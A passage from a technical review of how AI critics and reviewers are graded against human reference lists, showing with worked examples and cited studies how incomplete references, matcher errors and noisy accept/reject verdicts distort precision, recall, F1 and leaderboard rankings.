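In an example from Kim and colleagues that is harder to settle, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps this material internally and nobody expects the authors to publish it. Kim and colleagues classify this as missing knowledge of a field's norms, the weakness the experts most often noted in AI reviewers.

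But the AI reviewer's instructions included *Nature*'s own criteria, one of which is whether the reporting is "sufficiently detailed and transparent to enable reproducing the results". Read literally, that criterion supports the criticism, and the expert was applying an unwritten norm. The point is therefore valid under a definition based on the stated criteria. If the people who set the task don't want such points, they need to put the norm in the instructions.

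A label can also cover less than the judge was asked to find. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered facts in source passages, for example by changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had language models answer questions from the altered text. Judges then had to compare the answers with the original passages and flag any factual error. The label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted error, so a judge that found a different one appeared to have raised a false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms by hand. In 22, the judge had correctly found another error, and none of the 25 was a genuine false alarm. The sample deliberately covered different kinds of answer, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is.

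A critique can make a true point that the task specification rules out. Of the 100 unmatched points from *Tree-of-Concerns*, 20 were limitations that the papers had already acknowledged. These points were accurate, but the task was to find unacknowledged limitations, so they don't meet its standard.

Datasets also differ in whether they count later evidence. Ryu and colleagues tell their grader to ignore anything discovered after a paper appeared, while *Tree-of-Concerns* takes almost half of its reference points from later papers that criticise the original. A flaw discovered five years after publication can therefore count in *Tree-of-Concerns* but not in Ryu and colleagues' dataset.

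### Whether divergence could excuse any error

A critic can be right when it disagrees with the reference, but a point's failure to match is no evidence that it is valid. The definition requires $V$ to be established from the work itself, preferably by someone who doesn't know which points matched, so a critic can't excuse a poor score just by claiming that its unmatched points were valid. The `..` complaint, for example, is not valid, because running the function shows that it rejects the path.

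Checks of this kind do find real errors. In the same sample from *Tree-of-Concerns*, 13 points were wrong. Some cited invented statistics, and others complained of missing comparisons that were in the supplementary tables. These 13 points and the 20 acknowledged limitations make up the third of the unmatched points that deserved no credit. Two thirds may be an overestimate of the share that did deserve credit, because the researchers were judging their own system's output. They admit that this could have biased them, especially on the 27 points that nobody else had raised.

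*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines AI models that review the output of other models and counts 1,995 false positives when the two models differ. A keyword search attributed 187 of them to gaps or differences in the reviewer's training, and in 136 of those the reviewer had said a feature or tool did not exist. The count also includes correct findings of existing defects, so some of the remaining false positives, which nobody has checked by hand, may be valid.

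The reviewer's own severity rating for a finding is a poor substitute for that check. Reviewers labelled 70% of the true positives as major or critical, but also 55% of the false positives.

### The four cases

A point is either valid or invalid, and it either matches the reference or doesn't. Single-reference grading sees only the match.

| | Matches the reference | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
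| **Valid** | Gets credit, rightly: the neighbouring directory | Gets no credit, wrongly: the symbolic link |
| **Invalid** | Gets credit, wrongly: the `..` complaint, if the reference mistakenly lists it | Gets no credit, rightly: the `..` complaint, if the reference omits it |

A critique can make a valid point that the reference lacks, and marking that point wrong is the more familiar error. Ryu and colleagues warn that such a point is "not necessarily incorrect or unhelpful", and for critiques of papers they judge precision without the reference. But in their code review tests, they count a comment as correct only if it matches an issue a human raised, so a plausible new finding lowers the model's precision.

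An invalid point that matches the reference gets less attention, perhaps because it requires a mistake in the reference. Such mistakes may be common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit of 98 consultation notes written by clinicians, which could serve as references for AI note-takers. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation, with 7 to 11 discrepancies each. These numbers depend on how strict the audit was, and some discrepancies may be omissions, which would penalise a more complete AI note rather than reward a false one. A grader that compares only verdicts can also give undeserved credit when the reference is accurate, as with the critic that calls the file function unsafe because of `..`.

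## How an incomplete reference changes scores and rankings

A critic gets no credit for a valid point that the reference lacks. How much this lowers the critic's score, and whether it changes the critic's rank, depends on how the grader splits the critique into points, matches them to the reference and counts the matches.

### Splitting, matching and counting

MetaCritique, a system by Sun and colleagues, is an early version of this procedure. GPT-4 first writes its own critique of the answer under review, which becomes the reference. It then splits both critiques into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. For example, "The check lets through neighbouring directories and `abspath` doesn't follow links" would become two units. Finally, GPT-4 decides whether the critique under test states or implies each unit of the reference. Recall is the share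 of reference units that the critique states or implies. On 100 test answers, GPT-4 made the same recall decisions as human annotators 85% to 87% of the time, about as often as another person did.

Only recall depends on matching. MetaCritique's precision comes from a fact check, so it doesn't penalise a true point that the reference lacks.

Many later graders use matching for both precision and recall, and *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of AI peer review, defines precision by matching. *Beyond Rating* (2026) uses a language model to extract the points from AI and human reviews, then uses Qwen3-235B to check whether each pair of AI and human points overlaps. An AI point counts towards precision if it matches a point from any human review. For recall, the grader compares the AI review with each human review separately and keeps the best result.

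Papers also differ in how they count repeated comments. Suppose a critic writes two comments about the neighbouring directory and nothing else. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* lets several comments match the same human concern, so precision is 1. *When Does a Second Model Help?* credits each planted error only once, so the second comment counts as a false positive and precision is 1/2. The two rules agree when a critic makes each point only once, as in the examples below.

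*CRITICEVAL* has its judge give each critique a single overall score instead of splitting it up and counting matches. The reference helps the judge, GPT-4-turbo, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings when it saw the reference and 0.47 when it didn't. A critic can also, in principle, score above the reference's 8. But GPT-4-turbo also drafted the references, and human annotators revised only about a quarter of those that critique a single answer. On that task GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84, while the next best model in the main comparison scored 6.03. It was probably the best critic anyway, but some of its lead may come from its resemblance to the references, and nobody can work out how much without a list of matches.

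### What apparent precision measures

Suppose a critic makes $n$ points, and a share $v$ of them is valid. The reference contains a share $c$ of those valid points, which is the critic's coverage. A perfect matcher then finds $n \times v \times c$ matches. If the reference lists no false flaws, none of the invalid points match, so

$$\text{apparent precision} = \frac{n \times v \times c}{n} = v \times c$$

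A critic that is always right therefore scores $c$. If the reference contains half of that critic's points, the critic gets 0.5, the same as one that is wrong half the time but whose valid points are all in the reference. The length of the reference also limits the score, so a critic that makes ten different points can't score above 0.5 against a reference with five.

Research on search engines suggests how low coverage can be. Search benchmarks list the passages that people have labelled as relevant to a query, and graders usually treat all others as irrelevant. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, had two language models debate the unlabelled passages and sent the unresolved cases to people. In material from two widely used benchmarks, where 6,976 passages were already labelled relevant, they found another 29,824, so the original labels covered only 19% of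 the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the method was about 95% accurate in a test and most passages are irrelevant, so even a low error rate could add many false ones. Ban and colleagues also found that the missing labels distorted the ranking of search systems.

### Two critics in the wrong order

Suppose a program has 12 real flaws and the reference lists 5 of them. Two critics each make 10 points.

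| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid points | 9 | 5 |
| Points in the reference | 3 | 4 |
| Apparent precision | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Recall of the 5 listed flaws | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Apparent F1** | **0.40** | **0.53** |
| True precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Recall of all 12 flaws | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| **True F1** | **0.82** | **0.45** |

Critic A is much better, but it does worse than Critic B on every apparent measure. Critic A found six real flaws missing from the reference, and the grader treats them the same as its one false point. Critic B found only one real flaw missing from the reference and made five false points.

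If A has the higher true precision, B overtakes it on apparent precision when $v_B c_B > v_A c_A$, or

$$\frac{c_B}{c_A} > \frac{v_A}{v_B}$$

The reference contains 4/5 of B's valid points and 3/9 of A's, so its coverage of B is 2.4 times its coverage of A. A's share of valid points is only 1.8 times B's (0.9/0.5), so B ranks above A even though A is the better critic. When critics are closer in quality, a much smaller difference in coverage can reverse their order. If 90% of one critic's points are valid and 85% of another's, the worse critic ranks higher when the reference covers 54% of its valid points and 50% of the better critic's. Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard are therefore the least reliable.

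F1 follows the same condition when both critics make the same number of points. For a critic with $n$ points and $m$ matches, and a reference with $r$ points, the formula for F1 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + r}$$

With $n$ and $r$ fixed, the score depends only on the number of matches. The formula can also rank critics in the wrong order. A critic that reports all 12 flaws and nothing else gets an apparent F1 of 10/17, or 0.59, while one that reports only the five listed flaws gets 1. Their true F1 scores are 1 and 0.59, respectively.

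### Why recall suffers less

A valid point that is missing from the reference lowers a critique's apparent precision but does not change its recall of the listed flaws. If Critic A deletes its six valid but unlisted points, its recall stays at 0.60. Its apparent precision rises from 0.30 to 0.75 and its apparent F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, while its true F1 drops from 0.82 to 0.38. A developer who optimises apparent F1 would prefer the shorter and much worse critique.

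But ranking A and B by recall also put them in the wrong order. A found three of the five listed flaws and six of the seven unlisted ones, while B found four listed flaws and one unlisted one. Recall against a partial list is an unbiased estimate of recall over all flaws only if the listed flaws are representative of the rest.

Machine learning researchers face this problem when only some of the positive examples in their data are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, describes the assumption that labelled examples are "selected completely at random", meaning that a positive example's attributes don't affect whether it gets a label. Under this assumption, according to *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2023), a paper on illegal blockchain transactions, researchers can estimate recall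 from the labelled examples alone. They still can't estimate precision or F1, because they don't know how many of the unlabelled examples flagged as positive are false alarms. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022), however, lists recall among the metrics that researchers can't calculate correctly from incomplete labels.

If the reference were five of the 12 flaws chosen at random, A would match 3.75 of them on average and B 2.08, so their average recall would equal the true values of 0.75 and 0.42. A single short list could still mislead by chance, but B would match four or more flaws in only one draw in 22.

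People list the flaws they notice and think worth reporting, so real references are not random samples of flaws. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from the best points in human reviews of *Nature*-family papers. They kept duplicates because they take agreement between reviewers as a sign of importance, so a concern that three reviewers raised appears three times. This is reasonable, but it gives extra weight to whatever reviewers notice most easily.

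The results for MetaCritique show how the choice of who writes a reference can affect scores. Human critiques had the highest precision of the five sources tested (83%), but their recall of 61% put them fourth on F1. AUTO-J (71%) and UltraCM (67%) had the highest recall. GPT-4 wrote the references, and both models learned from critiques generated by GPT-4, according to *CRITICEVAL*. The human critiques averaged 3.3 units, compared with 7.0 in the references, so they would probably have had low recall against any thorough reference. But part of the gap may come from patterns the two models learned from GPT-4.

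An incomplete reference can make recall too high or too low. Recall is too high if a critic finds a smaller share of the unlisted flaws than of the listed ones, and too low if it finds a larger share, as Critic A does. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) graded code review tools on 50 pull requests (proposed code changes) for which experts had listed 136 issues. In *CodeReviewBench*, they argue that an incomplete list makes recall too high because the denominator is too small, but the unlisted flaws that a tool finds are also missing from the numerator. They also found 41 concerns that at least three independent tools had raised and the experts had not listed. If those concerns are valid, adding them to the list would raise the recall of any tool that had found most of them.

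One response is to report recall alone. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether AI reviewers find more problems if they can also read the record of how a coding agent wrote the code. Average recall of 882 reference comments rose from 23.0% to 25.9% with the full record, and to 30.4% with an organised map of it. Reviewers lost no marks for comments outside the reference, valid or invalid, so a reviewer could raise its recall by commenting on everything. The references also came from comparing each program with one known solution, so they contain the flaws that this comparison reveals, which may not be the ones that the agent's record would help a reviewer find.

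### When the ranking survives

The penalty doesn't change the ranking when the reference covers the same share of each critic's valid points. If that share were 40%, A would have an apparent precision of 0.36 and B 0.20. Both scores would be far too low, but A would still correctly rank above B.

Equal coverage is plausible for two versions of the same critic, which probably look for similar things. It is less plausible when only one critic shares the habits of the people who wrote the reference, or when one is strong enough to find flaws those people missed.

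Even with equal coverage, F1 can rank critics wrongly. Suppose a program has 12 flaws and the reference lists six. Critic C makes four points, all valid, and two are in the reference. Critic D makes 16 points; eight are valid, and four of those are in the reference. Coverage is one half for both. D has the higher true F1, 0.57 against 0.50, but the lower apparent F1, 0.36 against 0.40, because the short reference makes D's long critique look more excessive than it is. Rankings by F1 are reliable only if coverage is equal and the critics make about the same number of points.

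Zhang and colleagues graded 11 tools against the experts' list, and also by whether developers on public projects acted on the tools' comments. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for F1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, since experts list issues comprehensively and developers fix only what matters to them at the time.

The agreement on precision suggests that coverage was similar enough across the tools to roughly preserve their order. With so few tools, though, the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. Both measures also treat some valid comments as errors, because no expert listed the issue or no developer fixed it, so they could agree and still share a bias. In a more reassuring separate check, experts judged whether 150 comments identified real issues without seeing the developers' responses or the automated grades.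 Their ratings of the tools also had a correlation of 0.69 with the precision based on developers' actions. Two authors work for companies whose tools are in the ranking.

A correct ranking doesn't make the scores accurate. A team that takes A's 0.30 as its true precision would expect seven of every ten comments to be false, when only one is, and might reject a tool it should use.

### Errors by the matcher

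The calculations so far assume a perfect matcher. A real one misses some true matches and accepts some false ones. Its sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-matching pairs it rejects.

False matches add up, because the matcher compares each point with every point in the reference. Suppose it wrongly accepts 3.2% of different pairs, the rate that Kim and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. If the errors are independent, a point that matches nothing in a reference of $r$ points gets at least one false match with probability

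$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^r$$

A longer reference improves coverage, but it also raises the chance that a false criticism earns credit, from 15% with 5 reference points to 48% with 20.

The errors also narrow the gap between critics' scores. GPT-5.4 missed 13% of true matches in the same test. With both error rates, A's expected apparent precision would be 0.37 instead of 0.30, and B's 0.44 instead of 0.40.

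The 15% and 48% are rough figures. The matcher may wrongly match a vague point such as "the path check is weak" several times, which would concentrate the false matches on fewer points. The 3.2% is also uncertain because it comes from three errors in 94 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%, which would put the figure for 20 reference points between about 20% and 85%. The test pairs may also have been harder than usual. In 29% of them, the two points criticised the same part of the paper in different ways, compared with about 9% of the differing pairs from two human reviewers.

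### Correcting for the matcher

If the error rates are known, a grader can correct for them with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the true share of matches, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity. The share that the matcher reports, $p$, consists of the true matches it accepts and the false ones:

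$$p = \pi s + (1 - \pi)(1 - t)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Kim and colleagues used this correction to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 had accepted 61 of 70 true matches and rejected 91 of 94 different pairs, so the corrected share was $(p - 0.032)/0.840$, where $p$ is the share of pairs it accepted as matches. The correction lowered the share from 6.0% to 3.4% for pairs of points from two human reviewers, but barely changed it for pairs from two different AI models, from 20.7% to 20.9%. It matters most when true matches are rare, because false matches then make up much of the total. The estimate is also least certain in that case, and the 95% interval for the human reviewers runs from 0 to 7.7%.

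To correct apparent precision, a grader needs error rates for comparing a point with the whole reference, not for single pairs. With those rates, the formula brings Critic A's score back from 0.37 to 0.30. The formula can't raise the score to 0.90, because it removes only the matcher's mistakes and the reference still lacks six flaws. The grader recovers $v \times c$ but can't separate $v$ from $c$ without some estimate of how many flaws exist.

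*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models that grade answers as right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction fails when its denominator, $s + t - 1$, is small, because dividing by it then magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

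Measuring the error rates once and applying them to every model causes a more serious problem. Suppose 40% of the points from each of two critics truly match the reference. The matcher accepts 87% of the true matches from one critic but only 70% from the other, perhaps because the second critic phrases its points unusually. If the grader corrects both scores using the first critic's 87% acceptance rate and a specificity of 0.968, the results are 0.40 and 0.32, even though both should be 0.40.

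Fiedler found an extreme case in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and other models judged their answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a comparison that confidently favoured the wrong one.

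Kim and colleagues' matcher was far more accurate than that, but their test set had no pairs of human-written points. They had to assume that the error rates carry over to human reviewers, which they call plausible but untested. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

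## Measured losses in peer review and code review

A score based on matching a reference depends on both the critic's accuracy and the gaps in the reference. To separate the two, somebody has to check every point the critic makes against the work itself, including points that match nothing in the reference. Kim and colleagues did this for peer review. In code review, Zhang and colleagues looked for issues that an expert list had missed, and also tried grading critics without a list.

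### Specialists who checked every point

The 45 scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The human reviews were the journals' own, up to three per paper. The AI reviews came from three models that were current in December 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews. Each model could make at most five points per paper and was warned that experts would check them.

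The scientists rated human and AI points by the same criteria and picked each paper's best and worst human reviewers. As before, a "fully positive" point is correct, fully significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct points | Fully positive points |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
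| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

Grading an AI review against human ones makes most sense if the human ones are better. Here the best human reviewer was right more often than any model, but GPT-5.2 made a larger share of fully positive points. The limit of five points probably helped the models by pushing them to drop minor complaints, while human reviewers were free to list typos. Even so, these human reviews were not clearly better than the AI reviews a grader might judge against them.

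GPT-5.4 then checked some 65,000 pairs of points for matches, and the researchers corrected the results for its known error rates. On average, one human reviewer covered 25.8% of another's points. If an editor graded human reviewers against each other by matching, their apparent precision would be about 0.26, although the experts judged at least 79% of their points correct. A single AI reviewer covered about 27% of a human reviewer's points, so by this measure it agreed with a human about as much as another human did.

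Reviewers agreed much more on which parts of a paper to comment on than on what to criticize about them. For 44% of one human reviewer's points, another human reviewer commented on the same part of the paper, and an AI reviewer did so for 64%. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part for 83% of the human points, but made the same criticism of that part for only 46%.

### What matching would have cost the AI reviewers

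About 26% of the AI points matched no point from any human reviewer. The experts judged 81.8% of these unmatched points correct, against 84.4% of the matched ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Evidence supported both groups equally well (93.5% and 93.2%).

If "correct" is the standard for validity, multiplying these averages gives a rough size for each of four groups: valid and matched, valid and unmatched, invalid and matched, and invalid and unmatched.

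| | Matches a human point | Matches none |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 62% of AI points | 21% |
| **Incorrect** | 12% | 5% |

A grader who relied on matching would deny credit to about 21% of all AI points even though they were correct, and give credit to about 12% that were incorrect. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages taken over slightly different sets of papers. The share of unmatched points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16% to 35%. That uncertainty alone means the 21% could be between 13% and 28%.

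The total score obscures much of this error. Apparent precision would be 0.74, not far below the 0.84 that the experts' ratings imply, because the undeserved credit offsets some of the lost credit. But a third of the individual points would get the wrong grade. A grader who accepted every AI point without reading it would be wrong about only 16% of them, so a match was almost no evidence that a point was correct.

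Many incorrect points matched a human one. The experts had to fail a point if any part of it was doubtful, so an AI reviewer could make the same criticism as a human and still fail because it got a detail wrong. Sometimes the human reviewer was probably wrong too.

Among correct points, the experts rated 63.5% of the matched ones as fully significant, compared with 57.6% of the unmatched ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers find the major concerns that humans also raise, and add valid ones that tend to matter less.

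The experts rated 48.1% of unmatched AI points and 54.8% of matched ones as fully positive. If only fully positive points deserve credit, matching would wrongly deny credit to about one in eight AI points and wrongly give it to one in three. The grader now gives too much credit overall, because the human reviews contain many minor points and an AI point can earn credit by matching one. PeerReview Bench, the benchmark the researchers built from this data, keeps only fully positive human points in its reference and uses them only for recall.

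### Why the real loss could be larger

These estimates assume a reference that pools up to three reviews. Many graders have only one. Suppose that each of three reviewers matches an AI point with the same probability, independently of the others. That probability would have to be about 36%, because

$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^3 \approx 0.74$$

A single review would then leave 64% of AI points unmatched. If about 83% of those were correct, more than half of all AI points would lose credit they deserved. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because human reviewers agree with each other more than independent ones would and some papers had fewer than three reviewers.

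False matches could also hide part of the loss. The matcher compared each AI point with roughly two dozen human points. At the error rate in the previous section, a point that matches nothing has about an even chance of at least one false match. Kim and colleagues' correction uses error rates for single pairs, so it may not remove all of these. If it doesn't, more than 26% of the points were actually unmatched. False matches would also put some unmatched points in the matched group, so the true difference in correctness between the groups could be larger than the measured one.

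The experts saw all the reviews of a paper together, so they could notice when a human reviewer had raised the same concern as an AI one. This could have led them to rate matched points more favorably, though the small difference in correctness between matched and unmatched points suggests that it had little effect.

Human references tend to lack checks of a paper's code. One example involved a paper that used neural networks to describe electrons in solids. GPT-5.2 compared the paper's code with the formula in the text. The code could do the central calculation in two ways, and the text didn't make clear which one the authors had used. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, had checked this. The expert was impressed and explained that reading code takes too much time to do regularly.

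There were other such cases. In their written remarks, the experts praised AI reviewers 28 times for inspecting code and 45 times for rigor about statistics and methods. Human references are therefore likely to miss flaws that are tedious to find, and a critic that looks for them will lose more credit than one that reads a paper as a busy scientist does.

### Verdicts are noisy references too

Many evaluations of AI reviewers compare verdicts instead of matching points. They test whether the AI reviewer would accept the same papers as the conference did. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested how reliable such verdicts are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reports these results from the 2014 experiment.

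| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rates, would have disagreed on about 39%, so the decisions contained some information about the papers.

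Suppose a benchmark uses committee 1's decisions as its labels and committee 2 is the critic. Committee 2 matches the labels on 123 of the 166 papers, an accuracy of 74%. A program that rejects every paper also matches 123, so accuracy against these labels can't distinguish the expert committee from that program. A measure based only on accepted papers would distinguish them, but it would still count half of the experts' acceptances as mistakes.

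The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was five times bigger, with similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process ran again. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at another conference, ICLR, without using duplicate committees, and its simulation for 2021 gives a disagreement rate close to 23%.

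According to NeurIPS (2021), the experiment covered 882 papers, and the committees disagreed especially often about which ones deserved a spotlight or a talk. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. If the accepting committee's decision were the label, a critic that rejected one of those four papers for that flaw would count as wrong.

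In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran simulations based on the 2014 data and attributed the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective assessments. If they are right, more careful reviewing would not remove most of the disagreement, because two committees can understand a paper equally well and value its strengths differently.

### An expert list that keeps growing

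*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers from 2015 to 2025. It describes a single-reference design as the norm for existing code review benchmarks, but doesn't count how many have it. Most datasets for writing review comments or revising code also use text-overlap metrics such as BLEU, so a sound comment can lose marks just for its wording.

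The survey's 44 papers on large language models use only 31 datasets among them, and ten of the papers use the same one. A gap in that dataset's references could therefore affect the results of all ten studies.

Khan and colleagues worry mainly about reviewers who express valid criticisms in different words. CodeReviewBench, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, shows how much the content of valid criticisms can differ too. It includes an expert list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Greptile, which sells a code review tool, compiled the first version. An engineer at Augment, which also sells one, refined it, and Zhang and colleagues then audited and revised it.

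To find issues still missing from the list, they collected the comments from 20 tools that matched no listed issue and grouped those with similar text. The 41 unlisted concerns mentioned earlier are the groups that included tools from at least three independent families. For example, ten tools reported an off-by-one error in a style sheet, six noticed Java code that would crash if a value was missing, and five pointed out that unfiltered HTML would let an attacker run scripts on a page. If all 41 concerns are real, the list covers at most 136 of 177 issues, or 77%.

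Not all of the issues that several tools raised belong on the reference list. The researchers inspected the largest groups of matching comments and confirmed that many described real bugs, but others were minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it seems, because tools with similar training can make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues' results support this caution: points from different AI reviewers matched about six times as often as points from different human reviewers.

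The list also contains issues that probably shouldn't be there. All 20 tools missed the same six issues, four of which are small matters of style that experienced reviewers would usually ignore. At least three other entries are wrong or debatable. One is an objection to using a Python 3.13 feature in a project written for Python 3.13. Another is a complaint about a method that the programmer intentionally left unimplemented. A tool that correctly leaves these out scores lower on recall.

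Another round of expert review would improve the list of issues but not complete it. People have reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the issues were running out.

### Grading by what developers do

The other part of CodeReviewBench checks whether programmers act on a tool's comments, instead of comparing the comments with a list. If a critic warns about symbolic links in the file function and the programmer then makes the code resolve them, the comment counts as useful. A critic can therefore get credit for a flaw that no earlier reviewer noticed.

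A program scans public GitHub activity every day for pull requests that an AI tool has reviewed. GPT-5 Nano lists the tool's suggestions and the problems that the programmer addressed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that the programmer acted on. Recall is the share of addressed problems that the tool had pointed out. The researchers have used this method on more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools.

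More than half of the reviewed pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, which can mean that the comments were useless or that nobody read them. The researchers exclude these pull requests and those opened by bots, and limit how many can come from one person in one project, which leaves about 41%. Experts repeated 125 of the model's matching decisions to check them, and agreed with 86% of those they felt able to judge.

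This measure makes errors of its own:

- A programmer may agree with a comment but have no time to act on it, and the tool then gets the same score as if it had been wrong.
- Fixes in a later pull request don't count.
- If neither the tool nor the programmer notices a flaw, it never enters the calculation, so recall can look high on code that is full of undetected bugs.
- Programmers may prefer suggestions that are easy to carry out, which would reward trivial comments over difficult and important ones.

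Teams also choose their own tools, and some teams respond to comments more than others. The researchers adjusted for nine differences, including the size of the change and the number of human reviewers. The adjustment shrank the gaps between tools but left the ranking much the same (correlation 0.86). Unmeasured differences may still affect the results, and private companies may behave differently from public projects.

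### Why precision rankings agree and F1 rankings don't

As reported in the previous section, the rankings of 11 tools by the expert list and by developers' actions had correlations of 0.69 for precision, 0.53 for recall and −0.05 for F1. With so few tools, the recall correlation could be chance. The F1 result is surprising because F1 is calculated from precision and recall, and the rankings agreed to some extent on both.

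The rankings differ because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Programmers fix only some of the problems in their code, and in their data precision averages about 1.5 times recall, so F1 depends mostly on recall. The experts' list is more thorough, and recall tends to be higher there, so F1 depends mostly on precision. Tools that comment a lot usually have high recall and low precision, so they do well in the ranking based on programmers' fixes and badly in the one based on the experts' list. Two invented tools show the effect.

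| Measure and tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' actions, cautious tool | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Developers' actions, talkative tool | 0.55 | 0.50 | **0.52** |
| Expert list, cautious tool | 0.55 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| Expert list, talkative tool | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The cautious tool has higher precision on both measures and the talkative tool has higher recall on both; only their F1 ranking reverses. When Zhang and colleagues gave precision more weight in the formula, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.05 to 0.55 and then 0.66. A published F1 ranking therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as an issue.

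The two measures agreed better about changes within a single tool. The researchers found eight sudden shifts in the tools' daily F1. For five of these, they could also compare the tool's results on the expert list before and after the shift. Both measures changed in the same direction all five times, and in four cases the sizes of the changes were within three percentage points of each other. One would expect this if an incomplete list penalises two versions of the same tool about equally.

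### Whether unmatched comments are mostly noise

One defense of reference-based grading is that little is lost, because comments outside the reference are often worthless. Evidence from code review gives this some support. Zhang and colleagues had experts check 150 comments from 11 tools against the code. The experts judged that 60.7% identified real issues and about four in ten did not.

The exact figure depends on how one reads the experts' answers. The experts called 36 comments accurate, 80 partially accurate and 34 inaccurate. The code they saw included changes made after the tool's review, so a comment about a bug that the programmer had since fixed could look partly wrong. The researchers therefore counted 55 of the 80 partially accurate comments as real issues. This adjustment is sensible, but without it only 24% of the comments would count as real issues.

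The 60.7% also describes all the sampled comments, including those that programmers acted on. Programmers acted on roughly 54% of these tools' suggestions, when each tool is weighted by its share of the sample. Even if all of those suggestions were real issues, about 15% of the ignored ones must have been real too. The share is higher if programmers also acted on some false alarms, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much higher.

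Some critics clearly produce a lot of noise. Zhang and colleagues built a simple reviewer from 11 specialised AI agents and ran it on the 50 pull requests. In one configuration, it found 48 listed issues with an apparent precision of 17%, which implies about 290 comments. Even if it had also raised all 41 of the concerns missing from the list, and all of them were real, its precision would be only about 31%. Gaps in the list could be the main reason for its low score only if most of its other comments identified real issues that hardly any other tool noticed.

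At the other extreme, the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study made no more than five points per paper, and more than 80% of their unmatched points were correct. Treating an unmatched point as an error would usually be wrong for those reviewers but might often be right for the 11-agent reviewer. No single discount for unmatched points would be fair to both, so a grader has to check a sample of each critic's unmatched points.

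## Building a more complete reference

Checking every unmatched point by hand is slow, so many benchmark builders try to write a fuller reference in advance. They usually do this by asking several reviewers instead of one. The grader then has to decide how to combine their lists.

### Union, best match and agreement

Suppose three people review the file function, whose only flaws are the neighbouring directory and the symbolic link. Two report only the neighbouring directory. The third reports the symbolic link and also, wrongly, the `..` path. A grader could merge all three lists (the union), compare the critic with each list separately and keep the best score, or count only the points that at least two reviewers raised. The table shows the F1 four critics would get.

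| The critic reports | Union | Best match | Raised by two or more | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring directory | 0.50 | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.67 |
| The symbolic link | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both true flaws | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **1.00** |
| Both true flaws and `..` | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

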